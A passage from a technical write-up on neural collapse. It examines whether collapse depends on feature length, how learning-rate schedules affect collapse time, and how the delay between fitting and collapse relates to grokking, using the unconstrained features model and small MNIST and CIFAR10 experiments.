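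The CIFAR10 collapse time is also uncertain, so "six times sooner" is a ratio of two uncertain numbers. The runs first met the criterion at epoch 660, the last one logged, and Rupa treats 660 as an upper limit on the collapse time.

### Does collapse wait for a certain feature length?

Rupa's main proposal is that collapse sets in when the average length of the last-layer features falls to a characteristic value. In 12 runs of the fully connected network on MNIST, with various widths, depths and weight decays, this value averaged 1.05, with a standard deviation of 0.07. It ranged from 0.90 to 5.9 across combinations of network and dataset, but varied by less than 8 per cent within each combination.

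A short calculation in the UFM explains why the value is so stable. Suppose the features and the classifier have collapsed to a simplex ETF, with all vectors of length $r$. The correct score is then $r^2$ and each wrong score is $-r^2/(K-1)$. The squared error plus the weight penalty for one class is

$$(r^2-1)^2+\frac{r^4}{K-1}+\lambda r^2,$$

and it is lowest at

$$r^2=\frac{K-1}{K}\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{2}\right).$$

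For ten classes, this gives a length of 0.95, close to the measured 1.05. The targets of 0 and 1 set the scale, and changing $\lambda$ from 0.00001 to 0.0001 changes the length by less than 0.005 per cent. The characteristic length is thus the length that features reach by the end of training with squared error, and the calculation gives no reason to think it triggers collapse.

Rupa tested this directly. At the end of the cross-entropy phase, the standard network's features had an average length of 16. Rupa multiplied the last hidden layer's weights by 0.3 in one copy of the network and by 3 in another, which changed the average length to 4.9 and 49. Rupa then continued training with squared error.

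| Length after rescaling | Length at collapse | Epoch of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 1.09 | 317 ± 6 |
| 16 (unchanged) | 1.10 | 287 ± 35 |
| 49 | 1.05 | 317 ± 46 |

The features in all three versions returned to the same length. The network that started at 4.9 took no less time to collapse than the others, although it should have collapsed first if collapse depended on the features becoming short enough. Rupa therefore describes the length as a sign of the collapsed state, not its cause.

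The characteristic length doesn't predict the time of collapse well either. The features reached it before NC1 crossed its cut-off in all 12 runs, but the lead varied widely, averaging 75 epochs with a standard deviation of 51. Training loss and gradient size gave just as much warning. The characteristic length also depends on the cut-off, since the standard network's features had an average length of 1.8 when NC1 first fell below 0.05. It has no obvious counterpart under cross-entropy, where the scores have to keep growing. The networks measured in 2020 collapsed even though no target fixed the length of their features.

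### Learning rate and the training schedule

A plot of collapse against epochs can mislead if progress depends on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, as in the analysis by Jacot and colleagues. If this product is treated as training time, and the learning rate falls tenfold after one third of the epochs and again after two thirds, the first third accounts for 90 per cent of the total time. A curve that flattens right after a cut may still be falling at the old rate per unit of training time. Tripling the number of epochs in the last third would add only about 2 per cent to the total, so it would give little evidence of where the network would end up.

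An advantage of lowering the learning rate is that the imbalance between linear layers levels off at a lower value, as in the runs of Jacot and colleagues, but it also takes longer to reach that value.

With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0005 and no momentum, the imbalance shrinks by a factor of $e$ every 10,000 steps until it nears its floor. Cutting the learning rate tenfold makes the floor about ten times lower, provided the gradients stay similar, but each factor of $e$ then takes 100,000 steps. Getting from the old floor to within a factor of two of the new one takes about 220,000 steps. If the cut comes before the imbalance has levelled off, the rest of the descent to the old floor also becomes ten times slower. Collapse is therefore faster if the learning rate stays high until the measures stop improving and is reduced only then.

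The learning rate has an upper limit. When Rupa trained the fully connected network with the residual network's SGD settings, including a learning rate of 0.1, the features shrank towards zero without forming a simplex ETF. The momentum and weight decay also differed from the usual settings, so the learning rate may not have been the only cause.

### The delay between fitting and collapse

In *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, Sakamoto and Sato connect the delay between fitting and collapse to grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but becomes accurate on new data only much later.

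In the theorem of Jacot and colleagues, weaker weight decay greatly lengthens the time allowed for collapse but hardly affects the time allowed for fitting. These times are only upper bounds, so the theorem allows a long delay between fitting and collapse but does not prove that one must occur.

Their experiments provide evidence of an actual delay. They trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 200 neurons on MNIST, using AdamW and initial weights eight times their usual size. With a learning rate of $\eta = 0.001$ and a weight decay of $\lambda = 0.01$, the network fitted its training data early, while its features for unseen digits remained widely scattered within each class. By step 100,000, the training features had contracted almost to points, the scatter for unseen digits had shrunk, and test accuracy had reached 88 per cent. Under AdamW, a weight with no loss gradient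 shrinks by a factor of $e$ in $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, which is also 100,000 here, so the delay was about as long as expected.

With stronger weight decay, the contraction and the rise in test accuracy both came earlier and still coincided. The condition number of the class means approached 1 at about the same time. These results were obtained with decoupled weight decay, which supports the view that features can collapse under AdamW even when the classifier does not align with them. However, the enlarged initial weights make the delay unusually long, and it may be short in a network with ordinary initial weights.

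Sakamoto and Sato also explain why contraction should help on new data. They bound the test error using how well the classifier's rows point towards the class means and how widely unseen examples scatter around those means. They then show that this scatter is close to that of the training examples when each class has enough of them. Less scatter lowers the bound even if the classifier does not change. Because it is only an upper bound, it can't show that test accuracy could improve only after the contraction.

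Another study of grokking found that collapse came well before the improvement on test data. Sakamoto and Sato attribute the disagreement to that study's clustering score, which also improves when the class means move apart, as they do while the network is still fitting its training data. To avoid this, they divide the within-class variance by the squared length of the longest feature vector instead of by the between-class variance. The ordinary NC1 has the same weakness as the clustering score, so it can start to fall during fitting and make the delay look shorter than it is.
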